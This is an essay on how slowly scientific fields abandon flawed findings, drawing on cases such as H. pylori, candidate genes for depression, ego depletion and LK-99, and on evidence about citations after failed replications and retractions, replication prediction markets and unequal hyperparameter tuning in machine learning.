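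Family doctors were slower to prescribe antibiotics. In an American survey in April 1994, only 65% of generalists had ever prescribed them to eradicate the bacteria, compared with 99% of gastroenterologists. In Italy, only about a third of patients with confirmed ulcers received them from their primary care doctors between 1998 and 2000. *Do Primary Care Physicians Underprescribe Antibiotics for Peptic Ulcer Disease?* contrasts this with figures of 90% from American and German questionnaires, which may record what doctors thought they should do rather than what they did. This later delay had little justification, but career interests explain little of it, because family doctors had not built their reputations on the acid theory. The makers of acid drugs did not resist the new theory either, according to Thagard, although companies had little reason to fund trials of generic antibiotics.

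An earlier episode looks more like obstruction. John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958. In 1967 he asked the health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would take his pill and 50 would get the usual treatment. The authorities refused, and a year later his medical association fined him. Although Science-Based Medicine relies on a sympathetic biography, it notes that Lykoudis had never seen or grown the bacteria. Doctors were entitled to doubt him, but their doubt was a reason to run the trial, which would have been about as large as Marshall's.

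### Candidate genes for depression

In the 1990s researchers could not afford to scan whole genomes, so they chose genes that seemed biologically relevant to depression and looked for variants that were more common in depressed people. They favoured a variant in the serotonin transporter gene. When results were inconsistent, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed in 2003 that this variant raised the risk of depression mainly in people who had been through stressful events. Other researchers had cited their paper more than 8,000 times by July 2018.

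Genome-wide studies then showed that single variants have tiny effects. The strongest variant in a large 2018 study raised the odds of depression by about 4%, and a study would need roughly 34,100 people to have a good chance of detecting it. A review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 on interactions between candidate genes and the environment found a median sample of 345 people. In those studies, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them.

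In 2019, Border and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times, preregistered their main analyses and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they tested the most-studied variant against up to eight measures of depression and checked whether trauma or poverty changed its effect.

Only one variant had a significant effect of its own, and it was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. None of the interactions passed the threshold, which was lenient for so many tests. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. (One of them, DRD2, did show an association in one of the two main datasets.)

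Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression and stress badly. Border and colleagues simulated extreme measurement error by deciding half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records by coin toss. Even then, their study would almost certainly have detected an effect that a 1,000-person study had an even chance of finding. Their data also showed that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66%, so the measurements were good enough to detect a known cause.

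Choosing candidate genes was reasonable in the 1990s. The later delay is harder to defend, because researchers could have refuted large effects with far fewer than half a million people. If a study of 1,000 people has a 50% chance of detecting an effect, a study of about 2,700 has a 90% chance.

Some researchers have not given up the candidate-gene approach. In 2021, *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* reported no association and recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023) describes a general shift towards genome-wide studies. A 2026 review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, still considers interactions between candidate genes and exercise, but warns that any single variant is unlikely to have a large and reliable interaction with exercise.

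### Ego depletion

Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" in 1998 for the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. The idea predicts that people who have just resisted an impulse will do worse on a second task that requires restraint. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. It covered 83 studies containing 198 tests, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. A second team concluded that small studies had inflated this average, and its corrected estimate was close to zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis, who conducted the original meta-analysis, acknowledge this in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016).

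They then organised a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, which found no effect. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, made a fair objection to the task. In Baumeister's version, participants first got used to crossing out every letter *e* and then had to override the habit. The replication left out the first step, so its participants had no habit to resist.

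Dang later led a test in 12 laboratories with a different task and found an effect size of about 0.1. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with Baumeister on the theory, led another in 36 laboratories and found an effect size of about 0.06. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, replied that Vohs's test did not settle whether the effect exists.

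A small effect may exist. An experiment needs about 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.62, but about 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.1. Most of the early experiments were too small to detect such a small effect reliably, so their steady run of successes is poor evidence for it.

Believing in ego depletion was reasonable until about 2014, given what journals had published, and Dang's objection justified some caution about the first large replication. Since 2021, it has been hard to defend more than a small effect limited to particular tasks. Selective publication helps explain the long delay, as does a theory too vague to predict which tasks would deplete people. The expense of testing cannot explain it, because each participant only had to spend a short time in a laboratory.

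### Cold fusion and LK-99

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Other laboratories began trying to repeat the experiment within days. By early May, several had reported failures at a meeting of American physicists, and in November a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of fusion. A small group of believers continued the work. In 2019, a Google-funded team reported that it had found no evidence of it either.

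In July 2023, South Korean researchers claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Within about four weeks, other laboratories had traced a sudden drop in its resistance to a copper sulphide impurity and shown that pure crystals were insulators. Members of the original team kept defending the claim.

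These cases are less encouraging than they look, because neither claim became a paradigm and few people outside the original teams had built careers on either one. Physicists also rejected cold fusion partly because it contradicted nuclear physics they already trusted, so they were holding on to their own paradigm. Scientists who never changed their minds would have looked quick to reject a mistaken idea in 1989 and slow to do so in 1926. Geologists after 1966 and gastroenterologists after 1993 are better examples of specialists abandoning something they had believed.

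### Alzheimer's disease

The amyloid hypothesis is still disputed, so it does not belong in the table. The hypothesis holds that Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain, and that nerve cell death and memory loss follow. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins gave it its best-known form in 1992.

The strongest evidence for the amyloid hypothesis is genetic. Some inherited mutations that increase amyloid-beta, or make it more likely to clump, cause Alzheimer's in middle age, while a rare variant that reduces its production protects against the disease. Drug trials provide some evidence too. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, those given lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, declined 27% less over 18 months than those given a placebo. A second antibody, donanemab, gave similar results, and American regulators have approved both.

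Critics reply that the 27% amounted to 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which patients and their families might not notice, and that about one in eight people on lecanemab had brain swelling on scans. Many older people have amyloid plaques without dementia. Earlier drugs against amyloid failed one after another, and defenders of the hypothesis could always say that the drugs had been given too late or had targeted the wrong form of the protein. Some critics also accuse funders and journals of neglecting rival theories. In 2024 *Nature* retracted a much-cited 2006 paper on one form of amyloid because of manipulated images, but the genetic evidence does not depend on that paper.

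As of 2026, the strong form of the amyloid hypothesis is neither established nor discredited. The antibody trials make it hard to argue that amyloid plays no part. But clearing most of the plaque slowed the decline without stopping it, so other processes probably matter a great deal once symptoms have begun. The AHEAD 3-45 trial gives lecanemab to people who have amyloid but no symptoms. A clear benefit would strongly support the hypothesis, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because defenders could say that treatment should start even earlier. Researchers who persist with the hypothesis may prove right, as du Toit did about continental drift, or wrong, as Le Verrier did about a planet inside Mercury's orbit.

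### Which view the cases favour

The three older cases fit the weak-tests view best. Geologists, surgeons and gastroenterologists spent decades without decisive evidence, and most changed their minds within a few years of getting it. This again counts against Planck's principle. Careers seem to have mattered more before that evidence arrived, when surgeons would not enrol patients in a trial and Greek officials would not allow one.

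Candidate genes and ego depletion fit the selection view better. Researchers could have run adequate tests years earlier, but journals kept publishing small studies with positive results. Two other cases partly support the view that some inertia is useful, because geologists were right to reject Wegener's mechanism and gastroenterologists were right to ask Marshall for a trial. None of the four views explains the delay among family doctors, who mostly seem to have been slow to hear the news or to change a habit.

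Seven hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate how quickly fields abandon flawed paradigms. They also cannot cleanly separate the causes, because easy tests and low career stakes often occur together. The LK-99 claim was easy to test and almost nobody depended on it, while the radical mastectomy was hard to test and many surgeons depended on it. Ego depletion is an exception because it was easy to test but the stakes were high. It was abandoned slowly, though its loose theory and selective publication could also explain that. No case in the table combines a hard test with low stakes. The table also cannot include an example of the permanent trap in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, because it lists only discredited views.

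AI research agents would have helped in some of these cases more than others. By about 2012 they could have pooled existing genetic data and shown that the large effects reported for candidate genes were unlikely to be real. But they could not have surveyed the Atlantic sea floor from a computer, and Marshall's patients would still have had to wait a year to find out whether their ulcers came back.

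## What failed replications do to citations

Many supporters of ego depletion still believed in it after 23 laboratories failed to find the effect. To learn whether that is typical, several teams have counted citations to papers before and after a failed replication. The teams estimated in different ways how many citations a paper would have received without the replication.

### Counting citations in psychology

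In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported attempts to repeat 100 experiments from leading journals. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 of the original articles, all from 2008. Articles that failed to replicate lost 5% to 9% of their citations relative to those that replicated, a loss not statistically distinguishable from zero. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, studied 95 replications from the same project and found little change in citations, whatever the comparison group or the definition of failure. Because the two studies share most of their data, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

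Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They used citations from before the failed replications to predict how often the papers would have been cited if those replications hadn't happened. Actual citations were 14% lower than predicted on average, at about 21 a year instead of 24, and the gap widened over time.

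A paper that would otherwise get 50 citations a year would get 43 after a 14% fall, or 430 instead of 500 over ten years. Clark and colleagues cite earlier estimates that between 3% and 12% of citations after a failed replication are critical, which would be only one to five of the 43.

The long-run fall could be larger. Clark and colleagues describe 14% as an average, but it matches the immediate drop in their main model, in which citations also fall about 9% further below the expected path each year. After five years, the same paper would get about 27 citations a year, or between 22 and 40 in their alternative models. In Times Higher Education's *Papers that fail to replicate ‘less likely to be cited’*, Connor attributes the continuing decline to news of a failed replication spreading gradually. But psychologists were also growing more critical of their field's older methods in these years,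 and without comparison papers the study can't show how much of the decline that caused.

### Reading the citations

*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, by Tom Hardwicke and his co-authors, covers fewer papers in more depth. They examined four cases in which a replication strongly contradicted the original study, using a sample 23 to 211 times as large. They read 604 articles that cited the original studies, and compared each original study's citations with those of everything else published in the same journal and year.

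Support for facial feedback, the claim that smiling makes cartoons seem funnier, weakened somewhat after a failed replication in 2016. Citations to the original study fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019, while citations to papers published near it in the journal kept rising. The favourable share dropped from 88% to 78%, and the unfavourable share rose from zero to 7%. Support for ego depletion, which also had a failed replication in 2016, barely changed. Its founding study had 191 citations in 2015 and 199 in 2019, and the favourable share went from 79% to 77%. Three years may be too short to judge the replications' effect, but it is long enough for most authors to have heard of a 23-laboratory study in their own field.

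### Economics

The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, publishes comments that challenge its own articles, mostly by reanalysing their data. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) examined the 56 comments it published from 2010 to 2020. After a comment appeared, the original paper averaged 74 citations a year and the comment averaged 7. They saw no drop in each original paper's yearly citations, even after the comments they thought every later author should cite, though they did not run a formal test.

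Some of this may be honest disagreement. In a survey of the people involved, critics and original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution had survived. A reanalysis that gives a different answer leaves more room for argument than a large null result from new data, because people can dispute which analysis was right.

*Do Replications Make a Difference?* (Coupé and Reed, 2023) matched 204 replicated economics studies with similar unreplicated ones. In its preferred estimates, studies that failed to replicate received more citations than those whose replications had positive or mixed results. With looser matching, they received slightly fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

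### Why the estimates differ

The psychology results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Von Hippel estimated a 9% fall, but if his data cannot rule out zero, they cannot rule out a fall of about 18% either, so his estimate does not contradict the 14%. His sample of 98 articles also included some that replicated, so it had fewer than 98 failures. Clark and colleagues calculated that their method needed about 100 failed papers to detect the immediate drop reliably.

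Longer follow-up probably explains only a small part of the larger figure. Clark and colleagues had about five years of citations per paper after the failed replication, and von Hippel, writing in 2022 about replications from 2015, must have had a similar amount.

How a replication is published probably matters too. The Reproducibility Project published its results in one joint report, which drew attention to psychology as a whole rather than to any particular paper. Clark and colleagues found nearly half of the replications they collected by searching for individual reports, which are easier to connect with the study they contradict. But prominence alone doesn't guarantee a correction, as ego depletion shows.

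The choice of comparison papers may matter most. Findings that later fail tend to attract more citations than findings that hold up, even before anyone tests them, so the two groups' citations often follow different trends from the start. Suppose a surprising paper's annual citations rise by five each year until it fails to replicate, then level off. A duller paper replicates and stays at 40 citations a year throughout. An analyst who assumes the two were on the same trend will find no penalty for failure, although the surprising paper's annual citations have stopped rising. Coupé and Reed designed their matching to avoid this mistake. Clark and colleagues avoid it by comparing failed papers only with their own past, but this leaves no control for what else changed in psychology.

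Failed replications probably reduce citations modestly on average in psychology, but there is no clear decline in economics. None of these studies found that scientists abandoned a typical finding within a few years of a failed replication.

### Most citing authors leave the replication out

The size of the decline is uncertain, but the evidence that authors omit replications is much stronger.

| Original work | Later test | Citing articles that also cite the test |
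|---|---|---|
| 98 psychology articles | Joint report on 100 replications | Under 3% |
| Ego depletion, 1998 study | 23 laboratories | 18% in 2019 |
| Economics papers, when cited in three leading journals | Published comment | 20% |
| Facial feedback, 1988 study | 17 laboratories | 41% in 2019 |
| Ego depletion, 2014 study | The same 23 laboratories | Over 88% |

The last row is an exception, which makes some sense. The 23 laboratories used a version of the 2014 study's task, and the study had only 36 citations, so many of the people citing it had probably found it through the replication.

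Many authors may not have heard of the replication. Search engines favour papers with many citations, so a new replication ranks below the classic it contradicts, as the Association for Psychological Science's *A Little Help to “Self-Correction”* notes. Authors also take claims about a paper from other papers that cite it. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025), an analysis of 13 million pairs of citing and cited sentences, found that authors reported a paper's claim less faithfully when they also cited another paper that had cited it. Someone who learns about ego depletion from a 2012 review won't find the 2016 replication in it.

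Authors who do know about the replication are more critical, but many still side with the original. In the psychology cases, 127 articles cited both studies, and 60 of them (47%) cited the original favourably. About half of those 60 explained why. Across all the articles that defended an original study, by far the most common argument was that the replication used different methods or conditions. Some of these arguments are reasonable, like Dang's objection to the ego depletion task.

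Hardwicke and his co-authors found that, of the 45 articles offering these defences, only three had an original author among their writers, and nine had a past collaborator of an original first author. This weakens the careers explanation, under which we would expect the defences to come from people with a stake in the result. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because the count misses anyone who built a career on the same theory without working with the original team.

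### Retraction is a stronger signal

Citations fall much further after a retraction than after one team's failed replication, as expected, because a retraction carries more weight. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) reports a 2022 estimate by Kühberger and colleagues that retraction cut citations by about 60% compared with papers that had not been retracted.

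The remaining citations are mostly uncritical. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a count of post-retraction citations to biomedical papers, in which only 5.4% of the citing passages mentioned the retraction. In radiation oncology, 92% of 358 such citations treated the retracted paper as legitimate.

Recent surveys of single fields show that researchers still cite retracted papers, but their figures are poor measures of the problem's size. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* (2026) found that 462 of 515 retracted articles had been cited after retraction, and that the median article took more than two years to be retracted. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* (2025) found that 47% of all citations to retracted nursing papers came at least a year after the retraction. An article counts among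 the 462 even if it was cited only once after retraction, and some of the citing papers were probably already in press when the retraction appeared. The 47% also depends on how soon papers were retracted, since an earlier retraction leaves more time for citations to follow it.

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) made a better comparison by matching 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations at the time of retraction, then following both groups for five years. Retracted papers with many earlier citations clearly lost the most citations in absolute numbers. The pattern was weaker in percentage terms, and papers with 9 to 30 earlier citations did not differ significantly from those with more than 30.

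Memon and colleagues had expected this from a model of how news spreads through a network. In the model, people share news of a retraction mainly with those who already know the paper, because others have little use for it. News about a famous paper therefore spreads easily, while someone who read an obscure one may never hear that it was withdrawn. The model also implies, oddly, that a later retraction reaches more of the people who were misled. This is not a good reason to delay a retraction, since other scientists would build on the error in the meantime.

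Publicity doesn't reliably reduce citations either. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that citations after retraction rose more for articles with many news mentions than for articles with none. Some of the extra citations probably discuss the scandal, but others may come from researchers who never saw the retraction notice.

### Alerts in reference software

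If most authors who cite retracted papers don't know about the retractions, software could alert them. Zotero, a free reference manager, introduced retraction alerts in 2019. Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration* describes how the program marks retracted papers in a user's library and asks for confirmation when the user tries to cite one. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of these alerts. Memon and colleagues studied retractions from 1990 to 2015, so their results provide almost no evidence about it.

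Alerts for replications are newer than alerts for retractions and harder to build, because someone has to judge whether a later study really repeats an earlier one and whether the replication failed. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a community of researchers, keeps a database of such judgements. It offers a Zotero plug-in that tags papers that have known replications, and a search page that accepts a whole reference list. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* reports that the database covers more than 4,400 original findings but is incomplete. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, add that it is not representative, because researchers don't choose at random which studies to replicate.

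Better evidence is coming. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) uses more than 1,000 replications from many fields, with matched comparison papers, but its analysis is still preliminary. The same project has registered a randomised trial in which it tells authors about replications relevant to their preprints (papers posted before peer review). FORRT's *Making Replications Count* lists the trial's protocol but no results yet.

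### Authors that can check every reference

An AI research agent could look up every paper it cites, and every paper those papers rely on, each time it writes. Few people would do this by hand. The agent would have to search current databases rather than rely on its training data, where a retracted paper may look like any other. It would still miss replications that nobody has published or catalogued.

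Such checks would deal with ignorance, which probably accounts for much of the slow correction in psychology, but they would do less about judgement. Among informed authors, 47% still cited the original favourably, which roughly indicates how much favourable citation would remain. The true share may be higher, because authors who mention a failed replication are more likely to be sceptics in the first place. Von Hippel proposed that journals require authors to cite replications alongside the original finding. An operator could already impose that rule on its agents, and could also require them to state a reason whenever they side with the original.

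The trial with preprint authors should give the first direct estimate of how much this would achieve. If authors who receive a notification change what they cite, easier checking could remove much of the delay. If they carry on as before, agents that imitate them will probably find the replication, cite it and keep relying on the original.

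## Why researchers cite findings they expect to fail

Researchers can often tell that a finding is weak before anyone has tried to repeat it. Some authors keep citing a finding after it fails because they never heard about the failure, but that cannot explain why researchers would cite a weak finding that early.

### How well people predict replications

A prediction market lets people bet on whether a replication will succeed. A share might pay $1 if the new study finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and nothing otherwise. If shares trade at 45 cents, a psychologist who puts the chance of success at 20% can expect to profit by selling, and her sale pushes the price down. The final price serves as the group's estimate. In a survey, researchers ask each person for a probability and average the answers.

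Researchers ran prediction markets alongside three large replication projects. In the table, a market was right if its price was above 50% for a paper that replicated or below 50% for one that failed. The last column shows how often someone would have been right by predicting the more common outcome for every paper.

| Project | Papers with a market | Replicated | Market was right | Same guess every time |
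|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 41 | 39% | 71% | 61% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 62% |

(Across all 100 studies in the psychology project, 36% replicated by statistical significance and 39% in the judgement of the teams that repeated them.)

The markets predicted replication well for the *Nature* and *Science* papers and fairly well in psychology, where a plain survey got only 58% right, according to The Psychologist. In economics, every price was above 50%, so the market predicted that all 18 papers would replicate and was wrong about seven. Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports that their average belief was about 10 percentage points above the observed replication rate.

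SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, has since run a larger test. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion of statistical significance in the original direction, 49% of the attempts succeeded, although the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

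Two teams had forecast whether the findings of about 3,000 papers would replicate. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, while repliCATS had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked both sets of forecasts against 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. Each team rated a paper that replicated above one that failed about 76% of the time. The press release, Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives success rates of 76% and 78%, but those use whichever way of scoring the forecasts did best. With only 37 replications, any of these figures could easily be off by ten points.

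*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of only 0.23 with replicability.

Forecasting replications at this level doesn't seem to require much expertise. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate judged 27 prominent findings and were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Alvaro de Menard, a pseudonymous blogger who is not an academic, took part in Replication Markets and described it in *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It* (2020). He skimmed 2,578 papers for about two and a half minutes each. He reports finishing first in three of the ten survey rounds and six of the ten market rounds.

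### Do weak findings get more citations?

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations to the 80 papers in the table, half of which had failed to replicate. By the end of 2019, the failed papers had about 153 more citations each on Google Scholar than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Papers that the markets had rated less likely to replicate also had more citations.

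After the replication projects published their results, the gap narrowed by about one citation a year, which is well within the margin of error. But the replications of *Nature* and *Science* papers came out only in 2018, so there was little time for those papers' citation rates to fall.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also looked at how later articles cited 34 of the 40 failures. Only 12% of those citations acknowledged the failure or any other conflicting evidence. The share was 15% for the *Nature* and *Science* papers, 12% in psychology and 9% in economics.

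Press coverage made the citation gap sound far larger than it was. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* said that non-replicable papers "are cited 153 times more", and put the figure at 300 times for *Nature* and *Science*. Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* and The Wire Science repeated the claim. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pointed out in a blog post that 153 is a difference in citation counts, not a ratio. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's own wording, "cited almost 16 times more per year", made the mistake easy to make.

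Their data allow a rough estimate of the real ratio. The 80 papers had 20,252 citing papers between them, or about 253 each. If the difference was about 153, the failed papers averaged about 330 citations and the others about 177, a little under twice as many. If the failed papers had received 153 times more, the papers that replicated would have averaged about three citations each. Times Higher Education got the yearly difference right but mistakenly gave the gap for *Nature* and *Science* papers as 38 to 44 citations a year. Those numbers are the two journals' impact factors, which measure how often a typical paper in each gets cited.

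Even the correct gap is less secure than the paper's title suggests. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that it is small and not statistically significant in psychology alone. Arslan and Eleftheriadou, in *Revised*, had already examined 99 studies from the psychology project and found essentially no gap. By 2018, studies that replicated had about 4% fewer citations than studies that failed, but the data are compatible with anything from a third fewer to a third more. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used 190 replication attempts and other measures of quality, and found that citations predicted quality weakly and inconsistently. De Menard found a correlation of −0.05 between yearly citations and the estimated chance of replicating for 250 of the papers in Replication Markets.

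The largest estimated gap comes from *Nature* and *Science*, where only eight papers failed to replicate, so a few famous ones could account for much of it. Carol Ting, whose letter prompted Gelman's post, also objects to calling a paper unreplicable because one replication missed a significance threshold. Her criticism is fair, but random misclassification would tend to hide a gap rather than create one.

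The safer conclusion is that researchers do not cite findings that hold up more often than findings that fail. That is still surprising if researchers can predict which findings will fail.

### What an author gains from a weak citation

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers demand less evidence when a result is interesting. Interesting papers attract citations, so the weaker papers in a journal would tend to be cited more. They cannot test this, because they did not see the papers that journals rejected. A commenter on Gelman's post offered a simpler explanation. Surprising results are more likely to be flukes and more likely to attract attention, so the pattern could arise even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard. Both explanations address how weak findings become prominent, but not why an author would cite a finding they doubt.

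A researcher may cite a finding she expects to fail because the citation is useful. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, authors choose references mainly to persuade readers that their own work is valuable. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, thought that citations reflect a source's usefulness rather than its quality. A paper on dieting might open by citing ego depletion to show that psychologists care about self-control, although the new experiment doesn't depend on it. The author may also expect a referee who works on ego depletion to ask for the reference. If many citations are like this, citation counts overstate how much researchers rely on weak findings. But a student who reads the paper's opening will probably take the citation as an endorsement.

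Authors also seem to lose little by citing weak work. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that articles citing a paper that failed to replicate received 25.6 citations on average, while articles citing one that replicated received 23.7, which was not a statistically significant difference. Articles citing a replicated paper were 6 percentage points more likely to appear in a journal listed in a major citation database, but among articles in listed journals, the two groups appeared in equally prominent ones. The 6-point gap might reflect a small penalty for citing weak work, or it might only reflect more careful authors choosing better references.

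Challenging a finding can take more time and carry more professional risk than citing it. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of 100 high-impact journals in which replications made up 1% of published studies, and a survey in which 54% of social science reviewers preferred studies with new findings. A researcher who spends a year on a replication may struggle to publish it, while everyone else in the field benefits from knowing the result. Even a sceptical sentence in an introduction could irritate a referee.

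An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how these incentives combine. An author thinks that a famous finding has a 35% chance of replicating. She can cite it as established or say that she doubts it. Publication is worth 100 points to her, and referees will accept her paper 60% of the time if she cites the finding without comment and 55% of the time if she criticises it. If the paper appears and the finding later fails, there is a 2% chance that someone holds the citation against her, which would cost her 20 points. Her expected payoffs are

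cite without comment: 0.60 × (100 − 0.65 × 0.02 × 20) ≈ 59.8

state her doubts: 0.55 × 100 = 55.

The researcher does better by keeping quiet. Her forecast hardly matters, because citing the finding would still be worth about 59.8 points even if she were certain it would fail.

Now suppose 40 later researchers would trust her citation, and each would lose half a point if the finding failed. If she stays silent, they lose 0.60 × 0.65 × 40 × 0.5 = 7.8 points in total, more than the 4.8 she gains. The field would be better off if she spoke up, but she would be worse off. Speaking up would be in her own interest only if the chance of being blamed rose above about 64%.

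The result depends mostly on the five-point difference in acceptance rates, which is a guess. If referees treated sceptical authors no worse than others, she would have no reason to hide her doubts.

### The forecasters are mostly not the authors

The author in the example knows that the finding is weak, but the evidence doesn't show that real authors do. The people who traded in the markets were mostly not the people who cited the papers. Forecasters volunteered, had a financial reason to be accurate, and answered a direct question about one claim at a time. An author finishing an introduction may never consider whether a finding she cites would replicate.

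A market price can also reflect more information than most traders have, because it combines what they know. One trader may notice a small sample, while another has heard that a laboratory could not repeat the effect. An author has only her own information, and the psychology survey suggests that even the average opinion of many researchers can be a poor guide.

De Menard found it hard to believe that academics knowingly cite false results, and thought it more plausible that they don't read the papers they cite. In a passage that Kling quotes in *Widespread statistical malpractice*, he says he can forgive an undergraduate for citing a retracted paper, but not someone whose life's work is research.

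Researchers who cite their own work are more likely to know whether it replicated, and those whose studies were repeated in the psychology project almost certainly knew. Yet Arslan and Eleftheriadou found no significant difference in how often researchers later cited their own studies that had failed to replicate and their own that had succeeded. Those who cited studies that had failed may, however, have sincerely believed that the replication was at fault.

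A better test would be to ask authors, before they submit a paper, to estimate the chance that each finding they cite would replicate. Comparing those estimates with how they described the findings in the paper would show how often they hide their doubts. If authors mostly believed what they cited, better forecasts could change their behaviour, but if they already had doubts, more forecasts would do little unless the incentives changed too.

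### Which reasons would remain if an AI system wrote the paper

De Menard's explanation might not apply to an AI research agent, since it can read every paper it cites. The agent could also estimate each finding's chance of replicating, although automated forecasts are still unreliable. None of the three machine methods in SCORE was consistently effective. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, then held a public competition in three rounds. It scored entries by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

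None of the ten teams scored below 0.25 in the first round, and all 15 did in the second. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only eight of 15 did in the third. That round had only 41 usable claims, which came from studies of health behaviour rather than from SCORE. The counts for all three rounds also use each team's best model, chosen after the results were known, so they overstate how well the methods work. The organisers said in Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that models would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a workable solution.

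The forecasts were somewhat informative. In the third round, 61% of the claims with scores in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. The scores are accurate enough for an agent to use them to flag a doubtful reference and look for more evidence, but a rule against citing low-scoring findings would exclude many that are true.

The other reasons depend less on whether a person or an AI agent writes the paper. Journals would still contain interesting but weak results if reviewers kept accepting them. Referees would still expect famous papers to be cited, and a language model trained on published papers may have learned to cite them anyway. The person submitting an agent's paper would usually still want to avoid annoying a referee, since that could hurt their career.

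The lack of a penalty is the easiest of these to change. An operator could check every reference an agent uses and penalize the agent whenever it presents a doubtful finding as established. In the example above, that would raise the chance of being blamed well above 64%. But the operator also wants the paper accepted, so the extra five points give her a reason to skip the check unless journals or funders require it.

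## How fast machine learning drops results that do not hold up

A machine learning researcher who doubts a finding can often download the code and rerun the experiment within days, while a psychologist may need months and hundreds of volunteers. Machine learning researchers also post papers online as soon as they finish them, and most of their claims are based on scores on public benchmarks. If easy tests and fast publication were enough, machine learning would correct itself faster than almost any other science.

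Machine learning replaces its methods quickly, but false claims of progress have survived for years in several of its subfields, usually because nobody had compared the old and new methods on equal terms.

### How unequal tuning produces a false gain

Before training a model, researchers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how much each training step changes the model. Trying different settings is called tuning, and it can change a model's score more than the choice of method does. Someone who invents a method has usually spent months tuning it, but may spend only an afternoon tuning the older method she compares it with.

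Suppose the two methods are equally good. Depending on the settings, each scores 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a normal distribution. The inventor tries 100 settings for her own method and five for the old one, and reports the best score for each. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five lies about 1.16 above it. She can therefore expect to report

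new method: 70 + 2.51 × 2 ≈ 75.0

old method: 70 + 1.16 × 2 ≈ 72.3.

Suppose a researcher tries 100 settings for her new method and 5 for the old one, and the new method's best score is 2.7 points higher even though the method is no better. Each of the 105 settings is equally likely to score best, so the new method will win about 95% (100/105) of such comparisons. Repeating the two winning runs won't expose the mistake, because the settings she found for her own method really are better. To expose it, she would have to try 100 settings for the old method too.

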